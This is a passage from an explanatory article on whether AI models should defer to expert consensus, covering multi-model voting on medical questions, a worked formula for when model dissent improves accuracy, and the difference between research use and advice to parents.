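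Discussion also made agreement less informative among three different models, even though they were initially unanimous on only 40% of the Vietnamese questions, compared with 72% for three copies of Qwen3-32B. Agreement among the copies still became less informative when they read each other's full analyses instead of a summary.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording the votes before any discussion and referring questions to a clinician when the vote is split. Stopping when the first votes were unanimous gave almost the same accuracy as the full procedure, with fewer calls to the model. Asking one model the same question five separate times gave better warning of errors than either set of votes.

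The questions were multiple-choice, and the models did not search for evidence. A developer can use early disagreement between the models to decide which questions need a literature search. When the models agree, the developer shouldn't count each one as an expert.

### Whether deference entrenches error

Critics of deference can point out that most of this advice favours the existing view. If researchers rely on models that follow that advice, fewer people may look for the experts' mistakes.

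The usual reply is that a model's dissent is often worse informed than the consensus it rejects. Tang and Lin's rule for changing an answer can test this, although they did not use it that way. Let a now be the share of claims on which the consensus is right, h the rate at which a model rejects a correct consensus, and b the rate at which it rejects a wrong one. On claims that are either true or false, dissent improves accuracy only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a).

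| Consensus right | How many times as often the model must reject a wrong consensus as a right one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Global Issues reports that the strongest systems in the UNESCO tests were right only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. Suppose that a model reads the evidence correctly 75% of the time and that the consensus is right on 950 claims out of 1,000. If the model always followed its own reading, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the experts, it would correct about 38 of the 50 errors but reject about 238 claims that were right. To correct more errors than it introduced, the model would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong consensus as a right one, but it would be only three times as likely.

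A more selective model could miss most of the experts' errors and still be right more often than they are, as long as it rarely rejected sound claims. If it dissented only when it had checkable evidence, such as a computer-checked proof or a retraction that removed the main trial, it might correct 20 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject five sound claims. The 20 and the five are invented for illustration. The model needs much less restraint in fields where experts are right only 60% of the time.

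The critics have a stronger case when it comes to research. AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most experts had believed, and a system that treated it as beyond question would not have tried. But a research system can look for errors in the consensus at little risk, because others can check its result before anyone relies on it. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's antibiotics has no one checking the answer first. A developer can therefore let a model question everything when it does research and still have it give the parent the standard advice and say how strong the evidence is.

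Dated answer keys could show whether a deferential model is merely copying the consensus. A tester would take the verdicts in force at the model's cutoff and separate those that reviewers later revised from those that lasted. If the model had been 95% sure of both groups, its confidence only reflected the official view. If it had been 95% sure of the verdicts that lasted but 75% sure of those later revised, it had identified the weak points in the consensus while still reporting it accurately, and researchers could use its less confident answers to decide what to study again.
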